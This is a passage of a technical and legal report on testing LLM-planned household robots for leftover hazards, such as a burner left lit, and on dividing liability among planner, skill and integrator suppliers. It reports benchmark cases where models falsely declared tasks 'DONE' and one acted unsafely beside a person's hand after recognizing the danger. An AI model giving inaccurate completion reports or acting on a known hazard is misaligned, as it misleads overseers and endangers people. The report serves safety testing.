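Of the model versions that learned from example trees and still produced valid ones, most included the guard in over 90% of the scenes that needed it. Builders who train a planner on their own rules risk losing the guard, because additional training made a Qwen model that had always included it leave it out. Even a model that scored 100% may not have protected the right object, since the score only measures whether the guard was somewhere in the tree. GPT-4.1 always included the guard, but its trees scored 0.48 for the order in which the robot handled the objects, about the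 same as the 0.5 that random ordering scores.

### When the model chooses among fixed trees

A builder can avoid these problems by writing each skill as a fixed tree and letting the model choose which to run. In *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* (2025), Chekam, Pastor-Martinez and colleagues used GPT-4 to activate ready-made behaviors, such as following a person, on a robot dog and a drone. Average accuracy from spoken-style command to execution was about 94%.

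*BT-Agent* (Hübel, Lilja and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having each fixed tree enforce its own conditions. The model selects a skill and its target, and a supervisor runs one skill at a time. Before the skill starts, its tree checks conditions such as whether the destination is known. On every tick, the tree checks for cancellation, a time limit and any guards specific to that skill. The model can't change or disable these checks. If one fails, the tree requests a stop, and the model receives a message identifying the failed check.

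The researchers tested this on a Boston Dynamics Spot robot dog running a 9-billion-parameter model on board. It completed 11 of 15 trials of tasks such as finding and photographing objects. In nine separate interventions, the command to the legs fell to zero after a median of 19 milliseconds, though the robot's body took longer to stop. After an operator interruption or a timeout, the model took 3.2 to 3.9 seconds to choose its next action. A robot moving at one metre per second covers about 2 centimetres in 19 milliseconds and more than 3 metres while the model chooses.

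Hübel and colleagues also ran 161 tasks in a text simulation. With a 4-billion-parameter model, BT-Agent completed 51.6% of them, compared with 41.4% for ReAct, the stronger of two simpler ways of prompting the model to choose skills. With a 27-billion-parameter model, both completed 62.9%. When the simulation injected faults, including failed button presses that the skill reported as successful, the larger model completed 56.7% with BT-Agent and 54.9% with ReAct.

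Every method used the same skills and checks, so these differences reflect how the model issues commands and what information it receives about failures. They do not measure the value of the guards. When the researchers reduced the failure message to the skill's name and status, success fell by two to six points. The text results also overstate performance. When the researchers repeated 39 tasks in a simulator with images and motion, only 57% of the successful text runs succeeded again.

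A guard in BT-Agent could stop CARRY while the burner is on, but someone has to write it. The guards on HEAT stop applying when HEAT ends. The supervisor ends the task when the model claims it is complete. A builder could make "no open duties" a condition for accepting that claim.

### When the model decides inside a single node

*SharedKV-BT* (Wake and Wagle, 2026) gives the model even less control. A person writes the whole tree, and each node offers the model a short list of choices for that stage. A node for grasping might offer two kinds of grasp and two objects. After the robot acts, separate software checks the result, and the tree advances only if that check passes.

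On a simulated pick-and-place task, a 3-billion-parameter model made 113 of 120 decisions correctly when each node offered a short list of options, compared with 90 when every node offered every option. The robot completed 18 of 30 runs with the short lists and none with all options. In the runs with all options, the model kept choosing to grasp the object after the robot had already grasped it, and the software rejected each attempt. Wake and Wagle note that hiding the invalid options would have had the same effect as the short lists.

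They also replayed 15 saved decisions from a block-stacking task to see what the separate check contributes. Without it, the model's own completion signal would have ended the task too early in 10 of the 15. In a broader set of simulated tasks, the check blocked seven of eight completion requests because the intended result had not yet been achieved.

All these checks read the simulator's exact state, which isn't available in a real kitchen. The model was also unreliable when it was allowed to abstain. It correctly abstained in 28 of the 30 cases without a valid choice, but picked the right value in only 17 of the 30 cases that had one.

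Commercial software also calls models from inside a tree. PickNik's *9.3.0* (2026), the release notes for the robot software MoveIt Pro, describes a node that sends an image and a question to Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and receives labelled points, such as one on each loose bolt on a panel. In the hot-water task, a node after POUR could have the planner choose between another cup, two more minutes of heat and BURNER OFF. The list would omit CARRY, so the model could delay turning off the gas but not skip it.

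### Giving a generated tree a limited place

The designs differ in how much the model can leave out:

| Design | What the model controls | What it cannot skip | How the burner could stay on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzuki and colleagues | The whole tree | Nothing that it has to write itself | The tree omits BURNER OFF |
| BT-Agent | Which skill runs next | The checks inside each skill | No skill checks for it after HEAT ends |
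| SharedKV-BT | One choice at each node | The stages and their result checks | The person who wrote the tree forgot it |

A builder who needs the flexibility of generated trees can combine the first two designs. The generated tree replaces the hand-written task inside ForceSuccess, and the stop check and clean-up branch stay outside. Every skill the generated tree calls is a fixed tree with its own guards, so CARRY checks for open duties even if the model has no information about that check. If the generated tree omits BURNER OFF, CARRY fails at its guard, and the clean-up branch turns off the gas while the robot is still at the hob.

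Software can use the skill contracts to check this arrangement before the robot moves. The hot-water sequence has five skills, including BURNER OFF. Each can fail or halt, so the sequence has ten ways to end early and one way to succeed. For each of these eleven endings, the software can work out from the contracts which duties may still be open and whether the clean-up branch has a step for each. If the model writes a tree that uses the oven, for example, the software will find a duty with no matching step, and the executive can reject the tree.

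## Testing the assembled robot for hazards left behind

Comparing a behavior tree with the skill contracts can confirm that every ending has a clean-up step, but it can't confirm that the arm will turn the knob far enough. Separate tests of the planner and the skills don't show this either, because planner benchmarks mostly assume perfect skills and skill tests usually start from a freshly reset kitchen.

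### When an easier grasp makes the robot less safe

*ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested planners together with simulated execution on 23 tasks. Ten contain a hazard the robot can deal with, such as a power strip beside a plant that needs watering. Eight are similar tasks without the hazard, and five are requests the robot should refuse. Five models from 2024 each ran 100 episodes per task, with objects in random positions, and software scored success and safety separately.

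In one pair of tasks, the robot had to move the power strip and then water the plant. When the watering can was awkward to grasp, GPT-4o mini watered the plant in 64% of episodes and did so safely in 36%. With an easier grasp, it watered the plant every time and never safely. The same change raised GPT-4o's safe completions from 45% to 73%. The easier grasp would count as an improvement in a test of the grasping skill alone, but its effect on safety depended on the planner.

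The benchmark also separates three ways of failing, all of which occurred with GPT-4o mini:

| Failure | What happened | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Missed hazard | The model's first answer was "no hazard" in a scene that had one | About 33% of episodes with a hazard |
| Unsafe action after recognition | It identified the danger to a person's hand, then cut a banana beside it without asking for help | 100 of 100 episodes |
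| Omitted prerequisite | It planned to move the power strip but left out the step of picking it up | 52 of 100 episodes |

A planner that is better at recognizing hazards would fix only the missed hazards. A guard on the knife skill could prevent the unsafe cutting, and a precondition check would catch the missing grasp. In 32 of the 52 episodes without the grasp, the robot still watered the plant, so a success score would not have revealed the mistake.

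Adding a skill can change test results even if the model never uses it. Qwen2-VL 7B never used the option to request human help on the electrical tasks, but its rate of safe completions rose from 16% to 37% when that option was on its list of actions. Builders should therefore repeat the whole-robot tests after changing the skill list.

The exact rates are out of date because the models are old. The safety score also depends only on the last recorded state, so a robot that waters the plant first and moves the power strip afterwards counts as safe. One task ends when the robot has lit a candle, and nothing checks whether anyone puts it out.

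### What the planner reports and what the robot did

*Benchmarking Physical Agency* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) introduced WorldLeague, a set of 60 simulated tasks such as stacking boxes or clearing a work area before delivering an apple. Across 775 episodes, eight vision-language models directed a robot through motion commands, and five learned policies controlled robots directly. Software scored the physical outcomes from the robots' recorded movements. Claude Fable 5.2 achieved the most goals, 13 of 60, one of which was already true at the start.

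After each episode, the vision-language models answered questions about the scene or what had happened. They answered everything correctly in 347 episodes, but in 249 of these (72%) the robot had earned no credit towards its goal. The robot earned no credit in 76% of all 480 episodes with these models, so perfect answers were almost no evidence of physical progress. A correct answer can describe a failed attempt, so these results do not mean that the models were misreporting.

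The models' completion messages are more worrying for a builder, because only 41 of the 279 episodes that a model ended with "DONE" had met the goal, and 196 had earned no credit. A test that stops recording when the planner reports success would miss anything still burning, as well as most of these failures.

WorldLeague also includes a test of missing feedback. With full feedback, GPT-6.1-Sol placed an object correctly and ended the task at its 41st decision. When Zhou and colleagues hid the status messages and failure reasons, the model reached the limit of 52 decisions without a verified placement. They ran each condition only once, so the test illustrates the problem but does not measure how common it is.

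### Does the skill follow the plan?

Even when a planner chooses a safe movement, the skill may not follow it. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* with a system adapted from the vision-language-action model π0.5. Its planner produces waypoints, each with a target arm position, a gripper state and a duration. A learned executor turns the waypoints into movements, but it also receives the camera images and the instruction.

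The researchers erased each target by replacing it with the arm's current position. They then measured two quantities:

S = change in movement when the target is erased ÷ change when only the executor's random noise differs

U = success rate with the original plan − success rate with the targets erased

On 64 recorded segments, erasing the target had almost no effect on the movement (*S* was 0.6%). On the same scale, changing the instruction had an effect of 158%, and swapping the main camera image had an effect of 281%. In 500 simulated episodes, the robot succeeded 91% of the time whether or not the plan contained useful targets, so *U* was zero.

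If the executor ignores the planner's targets, ordinary tasks may not suffer, because the executor can work out the usual movement from the image. But it could matter a great deal for safety. If the planner routes the pan around an oven glove, the executor may move it directly over the glove instead.

Greater sensitivity to the targets is not enough either. A simple attempt to strengthen their influence raised *S* to 348%, but success fell to 15% because the executor then relied too little on the images. A more careful method brought *S* to 42.6% and success to 96.2%, and erasing the targets now lowered success by 7.4 percentage points. Xie and colleagues trained each version only once and tested only one kind of system. They did not measure safety or repeat the erasure test on their real robot.

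A builder can run a similar test on the hot-water robot by keeping the starting scene the same, changing "front burner" to "rear burner" in the instruction, and recording which knob the arm turns. If the arm always turns the front knob, a correct instruction from the planner provides little protection.

These studies cover different parts of the problem:

| Test | What controls the robot | When it checks the outcome | Hazards after the task |
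|---|---|---|---|
| ResponsibleRobotBench | A planner with conventional motion control, or a learned policy alone | At the last recorded state | Not measured |
| WorldLeague | A planner with conventional motion control, or a learned policy alone | During and at the end of the episode | Not measured |
| Xie and colleagues | A planner with a learned executor | When the task succeeds or times out | Not measured |

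None of them measures how often a planner combined with learned skills leaves a hazard behind, so a builder has to measure that on the assembled robot.

### Let the task end, then wait

ElMallah and colleagues come closest to the necessary test with their simulated house. In two tasks, involving a heating pan and a water leak, the hazard keeps developing after the planner stops, and the software scores the house at a fixed later time. A planner that stops while the pan is still heating fails because the oil ignites 170 seconds after the smoke alarm. However, the robot uses idealized motion rather than learned skills, so the test can't detect errors such as a VLA turning a knob only halfway.

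Many simulators can't represent the hazard at all. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), a benchmark of household hazards, leaves out gas leaks and burning clothes because objects in its simulator have no temperature or contents. At least some of the tests therefore need a real kitchen, with a gas valve the tester can close from outside. For the hot-water task, the procedure could be:

1. Photograph the kitchen and start instruments that are separate from the robot's own sensors: a gas meter, a water meter, a thermal camera above the hob and a camera that covers the floor.
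2. Give the robot one or two ordinary tasks. Alt added such tasks because models that met a hazard immediately often suspected a test.
3. Ask for the cup of hot water, and don't tidy up or correct the robot.
4. When the robot reports that it has finished, leave it switched on and record for another 30 minutes. That is long enough for three quarters of a litre to boil away. If the pan is about to boil dry, close the gas valve and record the hazard.
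5. Compare the room with the photographs, including places that no hazard list mentions.

The last step needs a human reviewer. In *LEASH* (2026), a project on robot safety, software checks each simulated run for known hazards, and the reviewer then makes the final decision, counting any actual harm even if no rule describes it. In the kitchen, a tester might find a scorched cloth or a cupboard door open at head height this way.

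### Break the messages between the layers

Ordinary runs may contain few of the faults that the executive is there to catch, so the tester should also inject them. The hazard analysis supplies many candidates, but four faults test the main connections between the layers:

| Fault | How to inject it | What should detect it | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success | Make BURNER OFF return "success" while a small flame remains | Executive, from the burner sensor | Block CARRY, then retry or call a person |
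| Lost effect report | Delete HEAT's report before the executive receives it | Executive, which opened the burner duty when HEAT began | Keep the duty open and check everything HEAT could have changed |
| Stale entry | Replay an "off" reading from before HEAT, with its original time | Executive, from the time of the reading | Reject it and take a new reading |
| Interruption | Press the stop button while the tap is running | Behavior tree, through its stop check | Close the tap once the arm can move safely |

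Faults like these also happen without a tester causing them. According to *Skeptic*, a gripper command can finish without changing the intended object. *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (2026) warns that a language model that gets no explicit feedback from its skills may invent a plausible but wrong cause for a failure.

The tester should repeat the interruption at different moments, such as while HEAT has the gas open but unlit and while POUR has the pan tilted, because stopping a skill only at its start would miss the dangerous states. In the unlit-gas runs, the tester can connect the hob to compressed air instead of gas, and the flow meter can still measure the flow.

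For every fault, the log should show which layer detected it, how long that took and when the kitchen became safe:

```
08:07:30   BURNER OFF returns "success", flame still lit
08:07:33   executive rejects the result: burner sensor reads "on"
08:07:35   BURNER OFF starts again
08:07:55   gas meter shows no flow

detected by:      executive, after 3 seconds
made safe after:  25 seconds
```

If the hob's automatic cut-off puts out the flame instead, the backup worked but the executive failed to detect the fault. A record that says only "burner off" would not show that failure.

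Each fault also needs a matching run without it. Hübel and colleagues did this in their text simulation, keeping the tasks and settings the same. Their largest model completed 67.7% of tasks without faults and 59.2% with them. In one pair of runs with a smaller model, two control methods received identical observations until a blocked route appeared. BT-Agent then moved to another viewpoint and finished the task, while ReAct kept retrying until it ran out of attempts.

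However, task success is the wrong score for these runs, because it doesn't measure whether the robot left a hazard behind. In *Alpha* (2026), a fault-injection study of robot arms, a format check rejected a language-model planner's corrupted output, and task success fell to zero. Rejecting a corrupted command is sensible, but if the command was BURNER OFF, the burner is still lit and the robot still has to make it safe.

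### Two measures of what remains

The number of hazards remaining at task end, *R*, includes every remaining effect that could injure someone or damage the home. The tester counts these hazards when the robot reports that it has finished, gives up or reaches a time limit. Without the time limit, a robot could avoid a bad score by never declaring the task finished.

Time exposed to a hazard, *E*, adds up how long each one lasted:

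E = Σ (time made safe − time it became dangerous)

For the burner, the clock starts when the flame is lit and nothing able to turn it off is monitoring it, or when the pan boils dry. A flame under a full pan does not count while the robot is watching it. Three runs show why a builder needs both measures:

| Run | *R* | *E* |
|---|---|---|
| The robot turns off the gas before CARRY | 0 | 0 |
| It delivers the cup with the gas on, then returns after three minutes and turns it off | 0 | 3 minutes |
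| It leaves the gas on, and the tester closes the valve after 25 minutes | 1 | At least 25 minutes |

A final inspection would give the same score to a robot that left a flame unattended and then came back as to one that never left it. The value of *E* for the last run is a lower bound because the tester ended the hazard.

The builder should report *E* separately for each kind of hazard, since a minute with a wet floor and a minute with an unattended flame are not equally dangerous. The longest exposure matters as well as the average, because if 299 runs have no exposure and one has 30 minutes, the average is only six seconds.

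### How many runs are enough?

Suppose the robot leaves a hazard in a share *p* of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no hazard in *n* runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest value of *p* that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Runs without a hazard | 95% upper bound on the hazard rate | For a robot that heats water twice a day |
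|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | One hazard every 5 days |
| 300 | 1.0% | One every 50 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | One every 500 days |

These are upper bounds, so the true rate could be much lower. A single hazard in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%. To bring it back to 1%, the tester would need about 470 runs in total, with no second hazard. Discarding the bad run as a "glitch" and starting again would invalidate the calculation.

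At 45 minutes per run, including the wait and the reset, 300 runs take more than nine days of continuous testing and 3,000 take about three months. Fault injection can reduce the work for a particular hazard. A burner stays on unnoticed only if BURNER OFF fails and the executive misses the failure:

P(unnoticed flame) = P(BURNER OFF fails) × P(executive misses it | BURNER OFF fails)

If BURNER OFF works in 149 consecutive runs, its failure rate is below 2% at 95% confidence. If the executive catches 59 consecutive injected failures, its miss rate is below 5% at the same confidence. Multiplying the two bounds puts the rate of uncaught failures below 0.1% after 208 short tests, although the combined confidence is only about 90%.

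This shortcut is valid only if the injected failures are as hard to detect as real ones. A false success message in software does not reproduce a burner sensor covered in grease. The shortcut also covers only one hazard, so the builder still needs complete runs to find the others. Small samples are also a problem. *Alpha* used five runs for each combination of fault and severity, and even five successes out of five were compatible with a true success rate as low as 56.6%.

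### Why 300 runs in one kitchen are not independent

Runs in the same kitchen share knobs, lighting, camera angles and floor. Suppose the robot always leaves the burner on in one kitchen out of ten because it can't grip the knobs there. A tester who chooses one kitchen at random has a 90% chance of getting 300 clean runs. The formula would give an upper bound of 1%, although the robot leaves a burner on in 10% of runs across all kitchens.

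Spreading the same 300 runs over ten kitchens still leaves a 35% chance of missing every kitchen with the bad knob. With 30 kitchens and ten runs in each, the chance falls to 4%. For hazards that depend on the home, the number of homes tested matters more than the number of runs.

ElMallah and colleagues measured how much results can change between homes. The open-weight model Gemma 4 31B passed 42.0% of the tests in ten additional homes, compared with 60.3% for the same mix of tasks in the main house. Of the 11 tasks it had passed in the main house, it failed nine in at least one other home. A scripted program had completed all of these tests, so the tasks were possible.

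An average can also hide changes from run to run. When Zhou and colleagues repeated all 60 WorldLeague tasks with a different random seed, GPT-6.1-Sol's overall score moved by less than one point, but its scores on 11 tasks changed. A builder who looked only at the overall score could miss a new hazard, such as the robot leaving the burner on.

The tester should therefore vary the pan, the amount of water, the lighting and the starting positions within each kitchen, and report the results for each kitchen separately. Results obtained before an update to the planner, a skill or the prompt should not count towards the 300.

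### What an assessor should ask to see

A video of the robot delivering hot water demonstrates that it can do the task. To find out whether the builder has tested for hazards, an assessor can ask for specific records:

| Record | Tested robot | Demonstrated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | Every run, including failed and abandoned ones | A selection of successful runs |
| End of the recording | The hob, sink and floor long after delivery | The person taking the cup |
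| Evidence | Timed readings from separate instruments | The planner's statement that it has finished |
| Faults | Which layer detected each one, and after how long | None, or only failed grasps |
| Locations | Results for each kitchen, including ones the builder did not set up | One familiar kitchen |
| Software | The exact planner, skills, prompt and skill list tested | "The latest version" |

The builder should write and date the pass criteria before the first run. Otherwise the builder could see that the robot left a puddle and then decide that the test didn't require a dry floor.

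An assessor with only an hour can ask the robot for water and press the stop button while the tap is running. If the arm freezes, the water keeps running and the log doesn't show that the tap still has to be turned off, the assessor has found a serious defect without needing 300 runs. A good result is only weak evidence of how often the robot will succeed.

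## Dividing responsibility among planner supplier, skill supplier and integrator

The logs and version numbers an assessor asks for may belong to three companies. Rachman, Lemon and Brady observe in *What “Safe Robot” Means* (2026) that some robotics developers focus on software, others on hardware, and a few try both. Suppose one company supplies the planner, a second supplies HEAT and the other skills, and a third, the integrator, combines them with a robot body and an executive and sells the result.

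Each supplier can truthfully report good results for its own model without having tested the assembled robot. Only the integrator can test the assembled robot, but it may know little about how either model behaves outside its supplier's tests.

### What the robot safety standards cover

The main international standards come from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. They divide duties by type of robot and by whether a company makes the robot or puts it to use:

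| Standard | Robots | Main duty | Relevance to the lit burner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 (2025) | Industrial robots as supplied | Robot maker | Low: it concerns the robot before anyone gives it a task |
| ISO 10218-2 (2025) | Industrial robots installed for a particular application | Integrator | Higher: the integrator assesses the risks of the whole application, including its tasks |
| ISO 13482 (2014) | Personal care robots, including mobile servants | Manufacturer | Higher: it covers hazards from a robot's wrong autonomous decisions |
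| ISO 25785-1 (in development) | Industrial robots that must balance actively | Robot maker | Low: its special subject is stability |

Assessments under ISO 10218-2 and ISO 13482 can cover a hazard that no single component causes, because they consider what the robot does as well as its parts. Someone still has to identify the hazard, such as one involving a burner. Neither standard specifies how a planner supplier and a skill supplier should divide this work, and ISO 10218-2 does not apply to homes.

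Balancing robots need their own standard because cutting the power can make them fall over. Agility's Digit 5, a legged warehouse robot, reportedly stops or sits down to avoid hitting someone (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). That protects people near the robot, but sitting down in the corridor would do nothing about a flame in the kitchen. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards are being adapted too slowly to keep up with the technology.

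### Who counts as the manufacturer in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It places most duties on the manufacturer. This is whoever makes a machine, or has it designed or made, and markets it under their own name. An integrator that sells the hot-water robot under its own brand is therefore the manufacturer, even if it trained neither model. A care home that builds a robot from bought parts for its own use is also the manufacturer.

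The responsibilities of the company that supplies the robot's body depend on what it sells. An arm that cannot perform a specific application by itself is "partly completed machinery". Its maker must provide a declaration of incorporation and assembly instructions, and the integrator takes responsibility for the finished machine. But a robot that lacks only the software for a specific application its maker foresaw already counts as machinery. A company that sells a humanoid for kitchen work and leaves the buyer to load a planner may therefore be the manufacturer of a complete machine. It is untested whether "general household help" is a specific enough application.

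The planner and skill suppliers probably have no duties of their own under this Regulation. It covers separately sold software as a safety component if the software serves a safety function and the machine can work without it. A program that detects lit burners would probably qualify, but the planner and HEAT probably would not, because the robot needs them to do its job. A company that sells the burner monitor could therefore have more duties under the Regulation than the companies whose models cause the robot to leave a burner on.

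A home robot may fall outside the Regulation. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that are covered by EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment, and a robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment. It is unsettled whether a general-purpose robot is a "household appliance". If it is, the radio rules still require it to be safe, but their safety requirements are much less detailed. The same robot sold to a restaurant would not qualify for the exclusion.

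### Requirements that reach the burner

The Regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health. No component has to fail, so a lit, unattended burner can qualify even if every skill succeeded. The manufacturer must assess such hazards and then design the machine to meet a list of requirements. Several of them fit the hot-water task:

| Requirement | Possible application |
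|---|---|
| Errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations | The planner omits BURNER OFF |
| If safety depends on the order of starting or stopping, devices must enforce that order | The executive blocks CARRY until the burner is off |
| An emergency stop must not create additional risks | Stopping POUR must not leave hot water flowing |
| Stop controls must also stop related equipment if it could be dangerous and was designed to work with the machine | A motorized gas valve sold with the robot closes |
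| Losing the network connection must not lead to hazardous situations | A planner in a data centre goes offline while the gas is on |

Courts have not tested these interpretations. The requirement on related equipment probably wouldn't cover an ordinary hob with a knob, because nobody designed the hob and the robot to work together.

The manufacturer must also follow an order of priority: remove the hazard, then add protection, then warn the user about any remaining risk. Telling the owner in the manual to check the hob is therefore not enough if the integrator could have made the robot check it.

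The choice of safety mechanism affects who has to approve the robot. Under the Regulation, an outside body must take part in the assessment if a system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" uses machine learning to perform a safety function. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a model that stops learning before sale. An integrator can avoid the question by using ordinary code for the safety function, such as code that reads a burner sensor.

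### Updates and postponed AI rules

Suppose the planner supplier releases a new version that issues BURNER OFF less often. If the integrator planned for such updates, it remains the manufacturer and the robot must still meet the requirements. Another company that changes the robot in a way the integrator did not foresee becomes the manufacturer only if the change is a "substantial modification".

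To meet the definition, a change must create a new hazard and also require either guards or protective devices that involve changes to the existing safety control system, or additional measures for stability or mechanical strength. A new planner that fails to keep track of the burner could therefore be dangerous and still fall outside the definition. A private owner who modifies a robot for personal use does not become its manufacturer, even if the change meets the definition.

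The latest amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, left the January 2027 date unchanged. This European Union law, in force since 27 July 2026, took machinery out of most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. That article is not on the list of AI Act provisions the Commission must carry over. Unless the Commission adds something similar, an integrator will have to obtain HEAT's list of effects through its own purchase contract. The planner supplier may have a separate duty, because the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document capabilities and limitations for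 companies that build on them.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, criticize the change on behalf of European trade unions. They argue that manufacturers can use the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but that standards cannot create protections that the law lacks. Their objection is fair for duties such as data governance and quality management, but weaker for the burner, because the existing requirements on control logic and stopping remain in place.

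Integrators have good reason not to wait for the new rules. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to assess risks against current technical standards and take account of the state of science and technology to avoid liability. In published tests, planners have left appliances on, so an integrator would struggle to argue that the problem was unforeseeable.

Another proposal, Omnibus IV, would make electronic declarations of conformity mandatory. In February, CEMA complained in *Machinery sector only industry excluded from transition period in Omnibus IV* (2026) that only machinery makers would get no two-year transition.

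### Compensation after an accident

The Machinery Regulation sets out what a company must do before it sells a robot, while the Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers compensation when a defective product causes harm. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) still gave that deadline in late October. The new rules cover products placed on the market after that date, so no court has yet applied them to a robot. The 1985 rules still apply to older products.

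Model suppliers are more exposed under EU product liability rules than under the Machinery Regulation. Software can be a product in its own right or a component of another product, according to the recital reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the manufacturer of a defective product and the manufacturer of a defective component are both liable. A court judging whether a product is defective also considers the foreseeable effects of other products used with it, which could include how a planner and a skill affect each other.

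An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They also presume a defect if the product violates a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A manufacturer could therefore find it much harder to defend a claim if its robot violates the Machinery Regulation's stopping requirements. Effect reports and burner readings would be important evidence for either side.

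The Directive covers injury and damage to private property, but not damage to property used only for work. It would cover a fire in someone's home, but a restaurant might need another legal basis to claim for damage to its kitchen. The Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made some fault-based claims easier. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for such a law, but *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes lawmakers as split.

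### The United States

The United States has no general federal law covering household robots as the Machinery Regulation does. Workplace safety law requires employers to protect workers from recognized serious hazards, and companies must report dangerous defects in consumer products to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Compensation depends mainly on state law.

An influential summary of that law, the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, makes a component supplier liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it and the integration made the product defective. A company that only delivers HEAT's model weights is therefore less exposed to liability than one that adapts HEAT to the integrator's kitchen. State law may differ from the Restatement, and courts have not settled when software counts as a product.

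### What model suppliers put in their terms

In its 2025 developer guide for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a predecessor of ER 2, Google made developers responsible for keeping the robot's surroundings safe and warned that the model can make mistakes and that robots can cause damage. On the skill side, Physical Intelligence publishes openpi, its software for running π0.5, under the Apache 2.0 licence. Under that licence, users receive the software without warranties and must decide for themselves whether it suits their purpose.

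Such terms are a useful warning, but they don't give an integrator the information needed to act on it. An integrator told to "keep the surroundings safe" still doesn't know that HEAT returns with the gas on. The terms also have limited effect after an accident, because the Product Liability Directive prevents a company from using a contract to escape liability to the injured person. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but an integrator that builds it into a commercial robot is still liable for the robot.

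### Who answers for the lit burner

Before selling the robot, the companies should have exchanged at least these documents:

| From | To | Document | What requires it in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill supplier | Integrator | Skill contract for HEAT, including what it leaves running and what happens if it is stopped | Purchase contract |
| Planner supplier | Integrator | Results of switch-off tests, the inputs used, and notice of new versions | Purchase contract, and partly the AI Act if the planner is a general-purpose model |
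| Arm maker | Integrator | Declaration of incorporation and assembly instructions | Machinery Regulation |
| Integrator | Both model suppliers | Types of hob, hazard analysis and reports of incidents | Purchase contract |
| Integrator | Owner | Declaration of conformity, instructions and essential safety information | Machinery Regulation, if it applies |

If the skill supplier never listed "burner left on" in its documentation and the flame starts a fire in the owner's home, the owner's most straightforward claim in the EU is against the integrator. People can reasonably expect a robot not to leave a flame unattended, and the supplier's omission does not make the robot safer.

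The skill supplier's position is less certain. The integrator can argue that HEAT was defective because its documentation omitted a dangerous effect. The supplier can reply that HEAT carried out the instruction and that the robot's design lacked a switch-off step. The Directive exempts a component maker if the defect comes from the design of the finished product. The supplier's argument is strongest if a single trial would have revealed the flame, and weakest if the supplier knew that HEAT occasionally lights a second burner.

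| Cause of the fire | Who probably answers to the owner | What is untested |
|---|---|---|
| HEAT's contract lists the flame, but the integrator adds no switch-off | Integrator | How much care people may expect from a household robot |
| The contract omits the flame | Integrator, and possibly the skill supplier | Whether poor documentation makes a working skill defective |
| HEAT sometimes lights a second burner | Integrator and skill supplier | What error rate makes a learned skill defective |
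| A planner update drops BURNER OFF | Integrator if it authorized the update, and possibly the planner supplier | When a general-purpose planner is defective |
| The owner installs another company's version of HEAT | The new skill's supplier | Whether an integrator that allows outside skills has authorized them |

If several companies are liable, the owner can claim the full amount from any of them, and they then divide the cost. *EU Product Liability Directive 101* notes that a contract can limit the final manufacturer's right to recover money from a very small or small software supplier. An integrator that accepts such a clause could have to pay for all the fire damage even if HEAT caused the fire.

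The purchase contract should therefore require the skill supplier to list every effect it found in testing, state which hobs it tested the skill on, and promptly report any new effects. No such list can be complete, so the integrator still has to test the assembled robot.
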